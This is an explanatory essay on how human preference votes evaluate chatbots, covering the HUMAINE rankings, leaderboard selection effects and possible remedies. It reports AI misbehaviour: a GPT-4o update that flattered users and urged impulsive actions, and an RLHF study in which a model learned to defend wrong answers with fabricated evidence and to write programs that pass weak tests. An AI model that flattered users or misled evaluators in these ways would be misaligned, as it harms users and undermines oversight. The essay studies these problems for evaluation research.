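Prolific, a company that recruits people for online studies, runs a permanent comparison of chatbots called HUMAINE. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) reports its first results, from 23,404 people in the United States and the United Kingdom and 28 chatbots. The team recruited participants in 22 groups based on age, ethnicity and political affiliation. Participants chose their own topic and sent the same messages to two unnamed chatbots, at least three times. They then picked a winner or declared a tie on each of four qualities and overall.

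To turn these choices into a ranking, Petrova and colleagues extend the Bradley–Terry model to allow for ties:

$$P(A) = \frac{e^{\eta}}{Z}, \qquad P(\text{tie}) = \frac{\nu}{Z}, \qquad P(B) = \frac{e^{-\eta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = e^{\eta} + e^{-\eta} + \nu$$

Here $\eta$ is chatbot A's advantage over B for a particular participant. It combines the general difference in quality with adjustments for the participant's age, ethnic and political groups. The team later weights these groups to match the census. $\nu$ sets how common ties are. Two equally good chatbots tie with probability $\nu/(2+\nu)$, so a 10% tie rate corresponds to a $\nu$ of about 0.22, and a 65% rate to about 3.7.

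Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first overall, with a 95.6% probability of being the best of the 28 chatbots. Preferences differed most by age. A chatbot's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic ones. Magistral Medium, from the French company Mistral, ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those 55 and over. In the UK, it ranked second and tenth in the same age groups.

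Some of this movement in rank must be noise, because many of the lower-ranked chatbots were too close to separate. But the groups were of similar size, so noise should have moved the ranks about equally for age, ethnicity and politics. The larger shift for age is therefore probably real. HUMAINE still doesn't test personalisation, because the shift describes groups rather than individuals and the chatbots knew nothing about the participants.

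Participants declared a tie in 10% of overall comparisons but in 65% of those on trust, ethics and safety. Petrova and colleagues suggest that ordinary conversations rarely reveal differences in safety, and recommend testing it with special scenarios.

All three researchers work for Prolific, which has a commercial interest in showing that human evaluation is needed. Prolific's *Personalization needs real human preference* advertises HUMAINE and sells studies in which people judge personalised answers against their own chat history. The page claims that only real users can catch certain failures, but includes no comparison with automated tests. But the HUMAINE data are public, so others can check the rankings.

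### Users liked an update that OpenAI withdrew

People's choices can mislead even when the right people make them. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them towards impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. OpenAI finished the release on Friday 25 April and began to reverse it the following Monday.

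OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed its tests. The automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small share of users who were given the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy in its release process. It released the update because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

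The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signal, and OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI's A/B tests also count such ratings, along with side-by-side choices and usage, so the test of this update was partly circular even though the ratings came from real users.

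OpenAI gives no figures, so outsiders can't tell how strongly users favoured the update, but people in PRISM-X also gave higher ratings to more sycophantic conversations. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined conversations with Anthropic's Claude that had the potential to disempower users in ways they might regret. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual when that potential was moderate or severe. The paper suggests that short-term ratings may miss what people would want on reflection, or that people may really want to defer to an assistant.

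### Wrong answers that convinced people

Training can also make errors harder to notice. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual method of training a chatbot against a model of human approval. They trained one chatbot against reward models to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers. They trained another to write computer programs that passed two simple tests, which imitated how people had checked programs in a pilot study.

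People then judged answers from before and after training. For the reading task, 35 experienced readers had three minutes per answer. For programming, 10 students had ten minutes and could run the program on their own test cases. The table shows the share of wrong answers they accepted, counting only questions that the chatbot got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval of all answers | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
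|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading, people's judgments on the same kind of task | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After training, the share of correct answers was barely higher, but the chatbot's arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and its fabricated evidence was more convincing. Its programs were harder to read, and incorrect ones passed the students' tests more often. Carelessness doesn't explain the change, because the students spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests.

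The cause is in dispute. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report finding major bugs in the code that made the training unrealistic and easy to exploit. They corrected one of the experiments and found no evidence for the original claims. They acknowledge that their empirical evidence is only partial, but argue that the bugs are enough to put the original conclusions in doubt.

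The critique mainly weakens the claim that standard training misleads people. The evaluators still accepted more wrong answers, so the experiment shows that approval can rise without a gain in correctness. It is still unclear how often standard training produces wrong answers that people accept.

### Choosing the version that voters like

Developers can also select for human votes without training on them. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Chatbot Arena let companies test several unnamed versions of a chatbot and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4. The researchers disclose that many of them work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

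To measure the benefit of picking the better of two scores, Singh and colleagues secretly submitted the same chatbot twice. One copy scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other chatbots between them. Arena's reply points out that the margins of error overlap, so the gap could easily be chance. Both sides have a point, because a company allowed to pick the better score benefits even if the gap is due to chance.

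Singh and colleagues disagree with Arena about how large the benefit is. Their paper gives inconsistent figures from simulations, with a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. Arena objects that such figures depend on how much the researchers assumed the versions would vary, and estimates the gain from luck at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. A rough calculation supports Arena. With 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, a score has a standard error of about 6 points, so the best of 50 identical chatbots would score about 14 points too high, a lead that corresponds to winning 52% of contests.

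Fresh votes after release remove this luck because they had no part in selecting the winner. They don't remove real differences that appeal to voters, such as greater length or friendliness. The leaderboard's operators complained that Meta had not made clear that its Llama 4 entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Arena argues that it is good to help companies find their best version, which is true to the extent that votes measure what users need.

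Singh and colleagues also report that training a chatbot on data from the leaderboard raised its win rate on a related benchmark, ArenaHard, from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena replies that an AI judge scores this benchmark. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about how much the same training would raise the chatbot's win rate in human votes.

The rules have changed since then, but only partly in the way that the critics asked. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, a policy last updated in April 2026, compares with their recommendations as follows:

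| Recommendation in 2025 | Arena's policy in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish the score of every version, with no withdrawals | Companies can still withdraw unreleased versions, and Arena shares their results privately |
| Set a public limit on private versions, for example three at a time | Companies may test several, within the limits of Arena's system |
| List all retired chatbots | Arena keeps a public list |

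If a company tested a chatbot before its release, Arena marks the score as preliminary until enough fresh votes arrive. A company that wants a score for an early release must also confirm in writing that it will release the version it tested. If the two versions differ, Arena removes the chatbot until it can be tested again. These rules address lucky scores and substituted versions, but companies can still use private votes to find the version that voters like most.

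### Evidence beyond the first choice

One remedy is to measure delayed outcomes. *A Good Plan is Hard to Find* (2025) compared the plans people preferred with the plans that helped them. 126 users answered multi-step questions using plans written by language models, and they made 4,388 attempts and 5,584 comparisons between plans. Users did about equally well with the plans they preferred and the ones they didn't. They tended to prefer plans that were short or resembled the question, but neither feature predicted success. Neither the choices of reward models nor the success of AI agents that followed the plans reliably predicted users' success.

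This remedy works best when a task has a result that can be checked. No later test can establish which of two condolence letters a person should have preferred, though the person might judge them differently after a week. For research tools, *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* suggests running longer studies and recording how long users take and which citations they click.

Informed judgment can help when people would choose differently if they knew about an error. OpenAI's expert testers came closer to the truth than the A/B test did. But experts are third parties when the question is what a user wants. It makes sense to have experts check the facts, show the user any errors, and then let the user choose again.

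Higher stakes give people a reason to look carefully, but not the knowledge they need to judge correctly. Wen and colleagues paid readers $3 for each correct judgment and $1.50 for each wrong one, and the readers still accepted most of the wrong answers the model gave after training.

To reduce selective reporting, the company in the protocol above should report how many versions of B it tried and how each one scored, and it should collect the final choices only after it has picked a version.

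Automated tests can also complement people's choices by measuring faults that users don't penalise. After the rollback, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its release process and let behaviour problems block a release even when A/B tests look good. In June 2026, Arena added a leaderboard that counts behaviour such as file downloads and repeated attempts, and in October it added an index of failures such as unauthorised actions. But these measures can reintroduce proxies. Since October, for example, an AI judge has decided which of an agent's typed computer commands count as failures in one of Arena's scores.

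### Cost and repetition

HUMAINE paid £9 an hour, and a typical comparison took 15 minutes. Its roughly 24,000 comparisons would therefore have cost about £54,000 in pay, or £1,900 per chatbot. At the same rate, the 400-person protocol would cost about £5,400 if each participant spent 90 minutes. The simulated conversations in step 3 would cost about $640, at the 10 cents per conversation that Dou and colleagues reported.

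Paying participants can be a smaller burden than the staff time a study requires. The researchers who tested MyScholarQA received roughly $1,100 in total, but the study team also attended every interview, and one member reviewed all the judgments.

Collecting choices from people is also slow, and each new version of an assistant needs new choices. A developer who changes a prompt ten times in a day can't run a study each time, so simulators remain useful for quick experiments. For the company in the example, £5,400 would be excessive for a small change of wording but modest for a decision about how an assistant should use millions of people's chats.

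A human study repeated a year later doesn't measure exactly the same thing, because the participants, their requests and their expectations will have changed. A developer can partly allow for this by including the same two old assistants, unchanged, in every round. If people's choices between those two shift, the cause must be the people or their requests.
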